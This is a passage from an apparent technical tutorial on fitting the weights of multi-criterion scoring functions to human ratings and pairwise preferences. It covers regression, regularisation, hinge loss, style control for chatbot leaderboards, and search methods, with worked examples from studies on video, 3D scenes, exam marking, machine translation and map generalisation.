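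Some projects filter in the opposite direction. *MIRA* (2026), which trains a model to generate videos of hands handling objects, scores each video on three reward dimensions. It keeps a video only if at least two scores are favourable and none is unfavourable, or the reverse. This produces clear examples of good and bad videos for training. But any non-negative weights would rank the good videos above the bad ones, so the same filter would be useless for fitting weights.

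People find pairs selected for their trade-offs harder to judge, so they will agree on them less often than on everyday outputs. Designers should therefore keep a random sample of ordinary pairs for testing.

### How many votes per pair

Designers who can collect 3,000 votes could get three votes on each of 1,000 pairs or one vote on each of 3,000. More pairs are usually better for estimating weights, because they cover more trade-offs and the fit averages out random mistakes. But one vote per pair can't show how often people disagree, so at least some pairs need several votes.

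Extra votes average out random mistakes but not lasting differences of opinion. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the two can be separated by comparing how often one person changes their answer the second time with how often different people disagree. In the video study by Inbasekar and colleagues, different annotators disagreed on 33.1% of pairs, and the author who judged all 750 pairs twice changed their answer on 10.3%. If that person is typical, more than two thirds of the disagreement reflects lasting differences, though someone who helped design a study may well be unusually consistent.

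### What majority labels hide

Many projects reduce several votes to a majority label, which makes a 2–1 split look the same as a 3–0 one. Suppose 60% of annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the other 40% give it 0.2. Wherever the two groups disagree, the majority of a large panel will side with the first, so the labels will look as if everyone gave accuracy a weight of 0.8. Fitting to individual votes still produces only one set of weights, but it is a compromise between the two groups, and the designer can see the split.

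*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) similarly reports that majority voting on labels for hateful and offensive posts appeared to make models overconfident about the most disputed cases. The paper suggests that preference data may have the same problem but does not test this. It also notes, as a limitation, that a 2–1 split may just mean that one annotator misread the post.

With only two votes, there may be no majority. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, leaving their label to a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite answers in 2.5% to 29.8% of cases. Jha recommends keeping every annotator's label, which lets later researchers apply a different rule or none.

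### How unanimity raises agreement

Another option is to keep only the pairs on which all annotators agreed. This removes many mistakes, but it also makes the test easier. Suppose three annotators judge each pair. Half the pairs are clear, and each annotator has a 95% chance of choosing the more popular output. The other half are contested, and the chance is 60%. The table shows the pairwise agreement for a scoring function that always picks the more popular output.

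| Judgements used in the test | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Individual votes, all pairs | 77.5% |
| Majority labels, all pairs | 82.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 94.4% |

The function is the same in every row. Keeping only unanimous pairs leaves 57% of the total and raises the share of clear pairs from half to three quarters. The main agreement figures that Liang and colleagues report for e-commerce writing come from unanimous pairs, so they aren't comparable with figures based on individual votes. Jha's data suggest how severe the filter can be, since only 27.6% of comparisons had agreement both between the two experts and between the two crowdworkers.

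*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives direct evidence that contested items are harder to predict. Across all items, an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.305 with the average human score. On four subsets of the items that annotators disagreed about most, the correlation ranged from 0.103 to 0.295.

Requiring unanimity may also remove the pairs that a fit needs most, which are those where each output is better in some way. People with different priorities will disagree about these pairs, but they will agree when one output is better on everything.

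### A worked case: judging 3D scenes

*Code4Scene* (Ye, Mantri and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI coding agents build 3D scenes, in some tasks from written descriptions. The score for those tasks has three parts. Detailed alignment measures how many of the description's individual requirements the scene meets. Overview alignment is an LLM judge's score for the whole scene, based on four images. Physical safety measures how many objects have support beneath them and do not collide with others.

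To check this score against human preferences, the researchers had seven agent configurations build a scene for each of 16 descriptions. Seven students ranked the anonymous scenes in groups of three, from best to worst with no ties. For each description, seven groups covered every pair of scenes exactly once. Three students ranked each group, which gave 16 × 7 × 3 = 336 rankings. Each ranking gives three pairwise preferences, for a total of 1,008.

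The students ranked overall success separately from six specific criteria, such as spatial composition and physical plausibility, and they never saw the automatic scores. The researchers compared the total score directly with the overall rankings. But the students saw the same four images as the LLM judge and none of the 3D engine's measurements, so they could not penalise a collision hidden from view. This probably favours overview alignment.

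The researchers fitted the weights twice on 12 of the 16 descriptions. One fit maximised agreement with the students' individual preferences, and the other used a consensus ranking from a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. Both fits kept physical safety at 20% of the total. In the table, the weights within each part add up to one.

| | Adopted | Individual fit | Consensus fit |
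|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed alignment, share of total | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Detailed: identity and environment | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Detailed: content and quantity | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Detailed: attributes and materials | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Detailed: spatial composition | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Overview alignment, share of total | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Overview: match with description | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
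| Overview: layout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview: style and atmosphere | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Overview: completeness and polish | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical safety, share of total | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Physical: objects with support | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical: objects without collisions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weight on style and atmosphere changes most, rising from 12% of the total (0.60 × 0.20) to 55% in the individual fit. The LLM judge gives all four overview scores in a single response, so they probably rise and fall together, and style and atmosphere may have received the extra weight because it happened to track the rankings best. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the students cared about little else.

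The next table shows how many preferences each set of weights reproduced, including those for the four descriptions the researchers kept out of the fitting.

| Weights | Individual preferences, 12 descriptions | Individual preferences, 4 held-out descriptions | Consensus pairs, 4 held-out descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 580 of 756 (76.7%) | 200 of 252 (79.4%) | 73 of 84 (86.9%) |
| Individual fit | 611 of 756 (80.8%) | 192 of 252 (76.2%) | 69 of 84 (82.1%) |
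| Consensus fit | 611 of 756 (80.8%) | 188 of 252 (74.6%) | 67 of 84 (79.8%) |

Fitting raised agreement with individual preferences by 4.1 percentage points on the descriptions used for fitting but lowered it by 3.2 to 4.8 points on the held-out descriptions, so Ye and colleagues kept their existing weights. The two fits reproduced the same number of preferences on the 12 descriptions despite giving spatial composition quite different weights, so the data did not determine what that weight should be. Each fit estimated eight free weights from only 84 scenes.

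The result is weak evidence that the adopted weights are better. The individual fit did worse by only eight preferences out of 252, or four consensus pairs out of 84. The adopted weights also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had arrived at them by exploring human judgements on all 16 descriptions, including the four held out from the fits. For this reason, they call the comparison internal validation. A fair comparison would need new descriptions and should include equal weights, which this one did not.

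## Fitting weights by regression

To fit weights by regression, designers choose a loss, a number that grows as the scoring function departs from the annotators' judgements. A computer then finds the weights that give the smallest total loss. The choice of loss depends mainly on whether annotators rated outputs or chose between them.

### Least squares on ratings

For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error. If output i has the overall rating y_i and the criterion scores s_i1 to s_iK, least squares finds the weights that minimise

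Σ_i (y_i − b − w₁s_i1 − … − w_K s_iK)².

The constant b is the predicted rating of an output that scores zero on every criterion. It shifts all totals equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. At the minimum, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every criterion, because if a correlation remained, changing that criterion's weight could reduce the errors further. This condition gives one linear equation per unknown, and a computer can solve these equations directly.

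Exam marking is a good test of the method because graders actually add up points. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions in *Autorubric*. The data included the criteria each answer met and its total mark, but not the points each criterion was worth. They subtracted any manual adjustments from the marks and regressed the result on the criteria, each coded 1 if met and 0 if not. They left out the constant, so an answer that met no criteria had a predicted mark of zero.

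For the first question, seven weights came out between 0.95 and 1.03 and the eighth at 1.97. The graders had almost certainly given one point for each of the seven and two for the eighth. R² (the share of variance explained) was at least 0.985 for three of the four questions.

For the remaining question, about hybrid orbitals, R² was only 0.542, yet the weights were even closer to whole numbers, at 1.00 or 2.00. The main cause of the low R² was 13 answers that the graders had judged correct as a whole, giving them the full nine marks without marking any criterion as met. The formula has no constant, so it predicts zero for these answers whatever the weights. Each one therefore contributes up to 81 to the squared error but doesn't affect the weights. A rough calculation from the published mean and spread of the scores suggests that these answers alone would lower R² to about 0.5.

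Rao and Callison-Burch also blame the low R² on manual adjustments, which affected 51 of the 298 answers to this question. This is less convincing, because they subtract the adjustments before fitting the weights, and any leftover noise would probably have pushed the weights away from whole numbers. Weights can therefore be correct even when R² is low, just as they were misleading in Kitch and Shah's example despite a perfect fit. If the regression had included a constant, the 13 answers would have raised it and distorted the weights.

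### Logistic regression on choices

When annotators choose between two outputs, there is no rating to predict. The Bradley–Terry model instead predicts the probability of each choice from the difference between the two totals:

P(x preferred to x′) = σ(S(x) − S(x′)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Because S is a weighted sum, the lead is w·d, where d lists the differences between the two outputs' criterion scores. Fitting the weights is therefore an ordinary logistic regression with score differences as its inputs. One extra point on criterion k multiplies the odds of winning by e^(w_k).

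The regression needs no constant. Subtracting one total from the other cancels any constant in the scoring function and anything else the two outputs share, such as the difficulty of the request. Swapping the two outputs changes the sign of d, and the probabilities before and after the swap must add up to one. σ(w·d) and σ(−w·d) do, but they would not if the regression included a constant. A constant belongs in the regression only when designers want to measure a preference for a position on the screen, with d taken as left minus right.

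This matters because designers often record every pair as preferred minus rejected, as in the six-pair example. Every label is then "win", so a program that adds a constant by default can fit the data perfectly by making the constant very large, whatever the weights are.

The best weights are those under which the observed choices were most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

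L(w) = Σ_i log(1 + e^(−w·d_i)).

The slope of the log-likelihood is a sum over pairs, in which pair i contributes d_i multiplied by the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Surprising choices therefore affect the weights much more than choices the model already predicts confidently, which have almost no effect.

Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged but now makes the model more confident about every choice, so consistent annotators produce larger weights than erratic ones. Anyone comparing the priorities of two annotator pools should first rescale each set of weights to add up to one.

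### Why the six-pair fit never settles

The six-pair example shows how this fit can fail. Let a be the weight on accuracy and c the weight on clarity, both now free to take any size. Pair 2 has a lead of −a + 2c and pair 3 has a lead of a − 2c, so their combined loss is smallest when a = 2c, which makes both leads zero. With a = 2 and c = 1, the other four pairs have leads of 5, 5, 2 and 1, so the function reproduces all four choices. Larger weights in the same proportion give those choices higher probabilities.

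| Accuracy weight | Clarity weight | Loss from pairs 2 and 3 | Loss from the other four | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 2.773 | 4.159 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.386 | 0.454 | 1.840 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.386 | 0.145 | 1.531 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.386 | 0.007 | 1.393 |

The total keeps falling towards 1.386 without reaching it, so the loss has no minimum. A computer will increase the weights until it hits a limit on steps or precision, so their reported sizes will depend on that limit. This happens whenever some set of weights gets no pair strictly wrong. It is most likely with few pairs, many criteria and consistent annotators.

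The proportions do settle, at 2:1, which gives accuracy a share of w = 2/3. At exactly that share, pairs 2 and 3 are tied, so the function reproduces only four of the six choices. Any other share between 0.6 and 0.8 reproduces five, because it matches one of the two contradictory choices. The weights that maximise likelihood therefore don't maximise pairwise agreement. Logistic loss depends on how wrong each prediction is, and it is lower when two contradictory choices are treated as ties than when the function matches one of them.

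### What a penalty does

Regularisation makes the weights finite by adding a cost for large ones. The most common version, a ridge penalty, minimises

L(w) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights still reduce L, but by less and less, while the penalty grows ever faster, so the sum has a single minimum. The table gives the result for the six pairs.

| λ | Accuracy weight | Clarity weight | Accuracy's share | Choices reproduced |
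|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | near 0 | near 0 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 3.66 | 1.73 | 0.68 | 5 |
| Approaching 0 | no limit | no limit | approaching 0.67 | 5, or 4 at the limit |

The penalty changes the weights' proportions as well as their sizes. With a moderate penalty, accuracy's share ends up slightly above 2/3, so the function matches the judgement on pair 3 but not the one on pair 2. This is an accident of these six pairs and is not evidence that annotators care more about accuracy.

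With a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to the summed score differences, which are 6 for accuracy and 1 for clarity. The function then gets pair 5 wrong too. Shrinking the weights strongly towards zero therefore differs from shrinking them towards equal weights. Designers who want the fit to stay close to equal weights, or to their own weights, when data are scarce should penalise the distance from those weights instead.

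Criteria also need a common scale before a penalised fit. A criterion with widely spread scores needs only a small weight to affect the total, and a ridge penalty barely shrinks that weight.

Another common penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. This L1 penalty can set weights to exactly zero, which shortens the list of criteria. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes a logistic regression that ranks chatbots by users' votes and allows either penalty.

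### A loss that asks for a margin

The hinge loss stops rewarding larger weights once a choice is safely reproduced. For pair i, it is

max(0, 1 − w·d_i).

The hinge loss is zero if the preferred output leads by at least one point, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Without this required lead, or margin, setting every weight to zero would give zero loss. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, a safety-training method from 2024, also fits its weights with a hinge loss. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a margin to choose criteria. An LLM compares two answers on each criterion, and the method combines these comparisons into a lead for the preferred answer, concentrating on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

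On the six pairs, weights of 2 and 1 have a total hinge loss of 2, all from pairs 2 and 3. No weights do better, because two pairs with opposite leads always have a combined loss of at least 2. Weights of 3 and 1 also reach this minimum, as do weights of 5 and 3. Accuracy's share of the total weight can be anything from 0.625 to 0.75 at the minimum, so hinge loss is no basis for choosing within that range.

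Squaring the hinge loss removes this freedom. If pair 2 has a lead of m and pair 3 a lead of −m, with m between −1 and 1, their squared losses sum to (1 − m)² + (1 + m)² = 2 + 2m². This is smallest at m = 0, which restores the 2:1 ratio and the tie. Unlike the logistic fit, the squared hinge already reaches its minimum at weights of 2 and 1. Larger weights in the same ratio give the same loss, so the fit does not push the weights upwards.

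### Non-negative weights

Regression can give a desirable criterion a negative weight, especially if it overlaps with another. Suppose accuracy and use of sources have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, and overall ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and 0.4 with use of sources. With everything on a common scale, least squares gives

accuracy: (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.78

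use of sources: (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.22.

People gave higher ratings to well-sourced answers, but the fitted function gives sourcing a negative weight. This means only that, among equally accurate answers, those with better sourcing were rated slightly lower, which may well be noise. Using this function as a training reward would teach a model to drop its citations.

Designers can prevent this by requiring every weight to be at least zero. The fit then sets the weight on sources to zero and lowers the weight on accuracy from 0.78 to 0.60, since accuracy no longer has to offset a deduction. Replacing the negative weight with zero after an ordinary fit would leave the weight on accuracy at 0.78. In a longer list of criteria, that would make accuracy count too much relative to the other criteria.

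Kitch and Shah use non-negative least squares as their linear baseline. They report that it does at least as well in practice as unconstrained regression when the true preferences are linear and a better score never lowers preference.

### A penalised fit to video preferences

The video study by Inbasekar and colleagues combines a logistic loss, a ridge penalty and non-negative weights. An AI model scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten questions for each of 16 criteria, such as smooth motion and colour harmony. The researchers used the differences between two videos' average scores as inputs and the annotators' choices as labels. They fitted the weights to 1,653 votes on videos for 30 prompts and kept 1,043 votes on the other 20 for testing.

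They chose the strength of the penalty by five-fold cross-validation. For each candidate strength, they split the fitting votes into five parts, fitted on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. This selected C = 0.1, where C is 1/λ and smaller values mean a stronger penalty. The resulting function predicted 64.4% of votes in cross-validation and 62.6% of the held-out votes. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the function still got more than a third of votes wrong.

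After rescaling, semantic adherence (how well the video matches the prompt) had the largest weight, at 0.264, followed by composition and framing at 0.130. Five criteria had a weight of zero, including human fidelity (how realistic people look). Inbasekar and colleagues say these five lack a statistically significant signal beyond the other criteria, but the constraint can set a weight to zero without any significance test. They found the same five zeros with a penalty that mixes the L1 and ridge forms, but this is weak support at best because both fits used the same votes.

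The researchers decline to interpret the individual weights, partly because the survey asked for blind choices between whole videos and partly because annotators agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Blind choices alone are not much of an obstacle, since logistic regression can infer weights from choices.

Overlap between the criteria is probably a bigger problem. The 1,653 votes cover only 450 pairs of videos, all from the same six generators, and a generator that does well on one criterion tends to do well on others. Human fidelity may have received a weight of zero because other criteria already predicted the same choices, rather than because viewers ignore deformed hands.

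Inbasekar and colleagues fit the weights as a step towards ranking the generators. Their main result is that the weighted score, with a small deduction for inconsistent scoring, ranks the six generators on the 20 held-out prompts in the same order as the Bradley–Terry ratings from both humans and the AI model. But the plain averages of the AI model's scores on those prompts, also reported in the paper, give the same order, so the fitted weights made no difference to this ranking.

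### Three levels of weights

A single set of weights may suit no task well. In e-commerce, a customer-service reply and a product listing need different qualities, but fitting each task separately leaves little data for each fit. Liang and colleagues compromise by fitting weights at three levels, which cover all 69 tasks in their benchmark, the 13 categories that group them, and each single task. They start with global weights:

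global: Σ_all pairs max(0, 1 − w·d)²

category: Σ_category pairs max(0, 1 − w·d)² + λ‖w − w_global‖²

task: Σ_task pairs max(0, 1 − w·d)² + μ‖w − w_category‖².

Here ‖w − v‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two sets of weights. This term pulls weights towards those of the level above, rather than towards zero as is usual. If a task has few informative pairs, its weights stay close to its category's, but with more data they can move away. All weights must be non-negative.

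Before fitting, the researchers divide each score difference by that criterion's standard deviation. They don't subtract the mean, so a difference of zero still means equal scores. After fitting, they convert the weights back to the original 0–10 scale and make each task's weights add up to one.

They test the weights on queries not used in the fitting, using only pairs with a unanimous choice. Global weights reproduce 85.15% of the preferences, category weights 87.09% and task weights 88.96%, compared with 82.52% for equal weights. A neural network, the best of the more flexible methods, reaches 86.91% with the same criterion scores.

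The researchers chose λ and μ by measuring agreement on the same held-out queries, so these figures are slightly optimistic. They also found almost no change when they tried margins from 0.1 to 2. The formulas guarantee this, because doubling the margin doubles the weights at every level and leaves the rankings unchanged.

With all the data, the best settings were λ = 0 and μ = 0.03. These settings did not pull category weights towards the global weights, and pulled task weights only slightly towards their category's weights. The three-level method beat separate fits for each task by just 0.4 percentage points. Sharing helped much more when Liang and colleagues discarded most of the training queries.

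| Training queries kept | Average pairs per task | Global weights | Each task fitted alone | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 83.45% | 78.45% | 84.04% |
| 10% | 21 | 84.50% | 80.41% | 85.36% |
| 25% | 52 | 85.11% | 84.00% | 86.62% |
| 50% | 105 | 85.06% | 85.99% | 87.26% |

With 11 pairs per task, the best settings were λ = 3 and μ = 3, a far stronger pull. Separate fits began to outperform the global weights between 52 and 105 pairs per task. Since tasks have about 15 criteria on average, a designer with a similar list might need several pairs per criterion before a separate fit for a task does better than the global weights.

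Even in the full data set, 81 of the 1,069 combinations of task and criterion had no pair of answers that differed by more than half a point on that criterion. The preferences contain almost no information about the weight for such a combination, so that weight mostly reflects the category.

Liang and colleagues tested the stability of the category weights by resampling the queries 300 times and refitting the weights each time. In personalised discovery feeds, criteria for structure and format received the largest share of the weight in 99% of the refits. The user reviews category had only one task, and its weights were less stable. Style received 63% of the weight in the main fit but had the largest share in only 51% of the refits, with a 95% interval from 0 to 73%. High agreement on held-out queries does not mean that every weight is well determined.

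### Fitting length and then removing it

Annotators may respond to something the designers don't want to reward, such as length, and a regression that omits it attributes some of its effect to criteria correlated with it. Suppose overall ratings equal 1.0 times accuracy plus 0.5 times length, with accuracy and length on a common scale and a correlation of 0.6 between them. Least squares without length gives accuracy a weight of 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3.

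Including length in the regression brings the weight on accuracy back to 1.0. After the fitting, the designers can drop the length term from the scoring function so that longer answers get no credit for length itself. The same approach works for choices, by adding the difference in length as an input to the logistic regression.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, introduced this method for its leaderboard under the name of style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the model:

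P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each β is a model's strength. The four z terms are differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and each γ is the weight on one of them. For length, the researchers calculate (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B) and then standardise it. Before standardising, a 20-token difference gives 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. After the fit, the leaderboard ranks models by β and ignores the γ terms. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the method as estimating what preferences would be "if everyone has the same style".

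Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer that was one standard deviation longer by this measure had about 28% higher odds of winning. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the fit included only formatting but 0.031 when it also included length, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

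Style coefficients depend on who votes and on which models compete. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated them from 795 votes on assistants that AI agents had trained. Lists had a coefficient of 0.294, over nine times the 2024 value, though the 95% interval ran from 0.118 to 0.485. In a second round with retrained assistants, the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. Designers should therefore estimate a length effect from their own judgements rather than borrow a published one.

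It is harder to decide whether length is really a nuisance. A longer answer may win because it is padded or because it is more complete, and the regression can't separate the two unless another criterion measures completeness. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 French votes and found that controlling for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better, and the paper recommends publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. Arena, as the website is now called, extended the method to the sentiment of answers and similarly warns that a positive tone may accompany real quality.

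Removing the length term from a scoring function will usually make it agree with the original votes less often, because length influenced those votes. Designers can check the function more fairly on pairs of similar length, where the length term would have made little difference.

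## Fitting weights by search

Designers usually want the highest pairwise agreement, and logistic and hinge losses are substitutes for it. In the six-pair example, the weights that maximised likelihood did not maximise agreement. Search methods optimise agreement directly by trying many sets of weights, counting the choices each set reproduces, and keeping the best set.

### Why agreement has no slope

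A regression program improves the weights by following the slope of the loss, but agreement has no slope to follow. Suppose the weight on accuracy, w, rises from 0 to 1 in the six-pair example. The function's choice in a pair changes only where the two totals tie, and a tie counts as a miss. The totals tie at w = 1/4 for pair 1, 3/5 for pair 6, 2/3 for pairs 2 and 3, and 4/5 for pair 5.

| Weight on accuracy | Choices reproduced | Pairs missed |
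|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 3 of 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.6 | 4 of 6 | 3, 6 |
| Between 0.6 and 2/3 | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| Exactly 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 2, 3 |
| Between 2/3 and 0.8 | 5 of 6 | 2 |
| Above 0.8 | 4 of 6 | 2, 5 |

Between thresholds, the number of reproduced choices doesn't change, so a small change in w doesn't show whether to raise or lower it. A range of weights also ties for the best result. Accuracy counts about 1.6 times as much as clarity at w = 0.62 and three times as much at w = 0.75, but both weights reproduce five choices.

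With two criteria, a designer can find the best range exactly by listing the thresholds and testing one weight in each gap. With more criteria, each pair's tie becomes a flat surface that cuts through the space of possible weights, and agreement is constant within each of the resulting regions. A formula in *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) gives the largest possible number of regions. For N pairs and K criteria it is

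2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, K−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 1,468 pairs and 11 criteria this comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁵, including regions with negative weights.

If some weights reproduce every choice, a computer can find them quickly. Otherwise, finding the weights that reproduce the most choices is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every data set. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) presents an exact method, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Most projects therefore test only some of the possible weights and may miss the best ones.

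### Grid search

In a grid search, designers list a few values for each weight and test every combination. A finer grid can do worse than a coarser one. On the six pairs, steps of 0.25 give five values of w, and the best of these, 0.75, reproduces five choices. Steps of 0.2 give six values, but none reproduces more than four choices, because 0.6 and 0.8 both fall exactly on ties.

The cost multiplies with every criterion. For the 37 criteria in *EcomWriteBench*, even two values per weight would give 137 billion combinations.

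An advantage of small grids is that they show how many settings tie. *CAPE* (2026), a system that ranks software vulnerabilities by urgency, has four weights, and its designers tested every valid combination in steps of 0.05. If the weights must add up to one, there are 1,771 combinations. Many tied for the best ranking on the designers' example, and the weights they had set beforehand came close to the top. They kept those weights, arguing that picking one of the tied winners would be overfitting. They could instead have chosen the tied winner closest to their original weights, which would have kept most of their judgement and matched the best score.

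### Hill climbing and the tuning of METEOR

Hill climbing tests far fewer settings. It starts from one set of weights, tries small changes, keeps any that help, and stops when none does. Alshawi and Carter started from least-squares weights, which was sensible because a climb can get stuck where small changes don't affect the score. In the six-pair example, a climb from equal weights in steps of 0.05 stops immediately, because the neighbouring weights also reproduce four choices. A step of 0.2 would have reached 0.7 and reproduced a fifth.

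Climbing works better on a measure that changes more smoothly, such as a correlation with ratings. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, used one to tune METEOR, a score for machine translation that matches the words of a translation to those of a human reference. METEOR is not a weighted sum, but it has three parameters that do a similar job:

score = (1 − γ × f^β) × PR / (αP + (1 − α)R).

P is the share of the translation's words that match the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that the translation covers. A higher α gives R more weight. The fraction f measures how scattered the matches are, while γ and β set the penalty for bad word order. Since 2004 the designers had used α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5, values based on early experiments.

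Lavie and Agarwal ran a hill-climbing search once for each translation system in the training data, leaving that system out, and averaged the resulting parameters. Parameters tuned to the sum of people's adequacy and fluency ratings raised the correlation with that sum on test data from 0.570 to 0.578, a small but statistically significant gain. Even with only three parameters to fit, those tuned to adequacy predicted adequacy slightly worse on the test data (0.6171) than those tuned to fluency did (0.6191).

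A year later, Agarwal and Lavie (2008), in *Meteor, m-bleu and m-ter*, switched from ratings to rankings because annotators agreed more often on which translation was better than on what score to give it. They also replaced hill climbing with an exhaustive grid search, which is feasible with three parameters. The average rank correlation increased from 0.381 to 0.402 for English and from 0.217 to 0.284 for German. For English, α rose to 0.95, so the rankings depended almost entirely on how much of the reference a translation covered.

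By 2011 METEOR had up to eight parameters, including separate weights for synonyms and paraphrases. In *Meteor 1.3*, Denkowski and Lavie (2011) still searched them exhaustively, this time for the highest Kendall's τ. They computed τ as the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by the total. They tuned on judgements from 2009 and tested on judgements from 2010. The new version beat the old one in English, French and Spanish. In German it did better on the 2009 data (0.180 against 0.152) but worse on the 2010 data (0.155 against 0.170), and Czech showed the same pattern. Denkowski and Lavie attribute this to overfitting, caused by the small number of systems translating into these languages and the noisier translations. For the released version they tuned on both years together.

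### Tabu search on maps

Tabu search lets hill climbing move off a plateau. At each step it moves to the best neighbouring setting, even if that setting is no better than the current one, and it keeps a list of recent settings or moves that it may not repeat. It records the best setting found so far and usually stops after a fixed number of steps or a long time without improvement.

Taillandier and Gaffuri (2012), in *Designing generalisation evaluation function through human-machine dialogue*, applied this method to map generalisation, the simplification of geographic data for a smaller-scale map. A program can simplify a building in several ways, and five criteria measure how good each result is. The scoring function combines the criterion scores v_i as

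quality = [Σ w_i^p v_i^p / Σ w_i^p]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is a weighted average. A larger p gives more influence to the criteria on which a building does well. With two equally weighted criteria, a building that scores 100 on one and 0 on the other gets 50 if p = 1 and 71 if p = 2.

A user compared pairs of simplified buildings and judged them equivalent or one of them slightly better, better or far better. Each answer corresponded to a range for the difference between the two buildings' total scores, and any difference outside that range counted as an error. This is stricter than pairwise agreement, since a function could rank two buildings correctly and still get the size of the difference wrong.

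The search started from an expert's weights and changed either one weight or p at each step. Taillandier and Gaffuri do not report the length of the tabu list or when the search stopped. The error fell from 44.1% to 27.4% on the 100 comparisons used for fitting, and from 40.1% to 29.0% on 100 others. The decimals are odd, because a count out of 100 should give whole percentages. The improvement was about a third smaller on the new comparisons, but 11 points is still a large gain over the expert's weights.

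They attribute much of the remaining error to a missing criterion. When two versions of a building differed only in orientation, the user always preferred the one closer to the original, but none of the five criteria measured orientation. A companion paper, Taillandier and Gaffuri (2012), *Objective Function Designing Led by User Preferences Acquisition*, describes a simple check for missing criteria. Before fitting anything, designers show the user pairs with identical scores on every criterion. If the user prefers one version to the other, the list of criteria is incomplete.

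The companion paper also changes what the search minimises. Each wrong choice adds a penalty of 40 points plus the difference between the two totals, which run from 0 to 100. Including the difference lets the penalty vary with the weights even when the number of wrong choices stays the same, which gives the search a direction to follow. In the six-pair example, when w is between 0.6 and 2/3, only pair 3 is wrong, by 2 − 3w, so the penalty falls as w rises. Above 2/3, only pair 2 is wrong, by 3w − 2, so the penalty falls as w decreases. The search therefore moves towards 2/3 from both sides, but at exactly 2/3 both pairs tie and the penalty jumps.

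This time they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of settings and combines and mutates the better ones. It fitted three sets of six weights, for buildings with low, medium and high scores on preserving convexity. The fitted function got 5 of the 50 comparisons in the fitting data wrong, and 5 of 50 new ones. The individual weights look less reliable. As the convexity score rises, the weight on square corners falls from 32% of the total to 4%, then rises to 10%. Fitting eighteen weights to only 50 comparisons could easily produce such swings by chance.

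### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is useful when each setting of the weights takes a long time to test. After a few initial tests, it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that assumes similar weights give similar agreement with the human judgements. The model predicts the agreement for every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then tests a setting where the predicted agreement, the uncertainty or both are high, updates the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

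Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) used it in *MetaMetrics* to combine existing automatic measures of text quality, rescaled to between 0 and 1, into one weighted sum. For most tasks they tested 5 initial weight settings and 100 more. The table compares the result with equal weights on test data. The figures for summaries exclude the measures based on large language models.

| Task | Measure of agreement | Equal weights | Searched weights |
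|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Kendall's τ, averaged over four qualities | 0.151 | 0.174 |
| Question answering | Kendall's τ | 0.449 | 0.512 |
| Choices between AI answers | Share of pairs correct | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Translation, with a reference | Average of several correlations | 0.824 | 0.819 |

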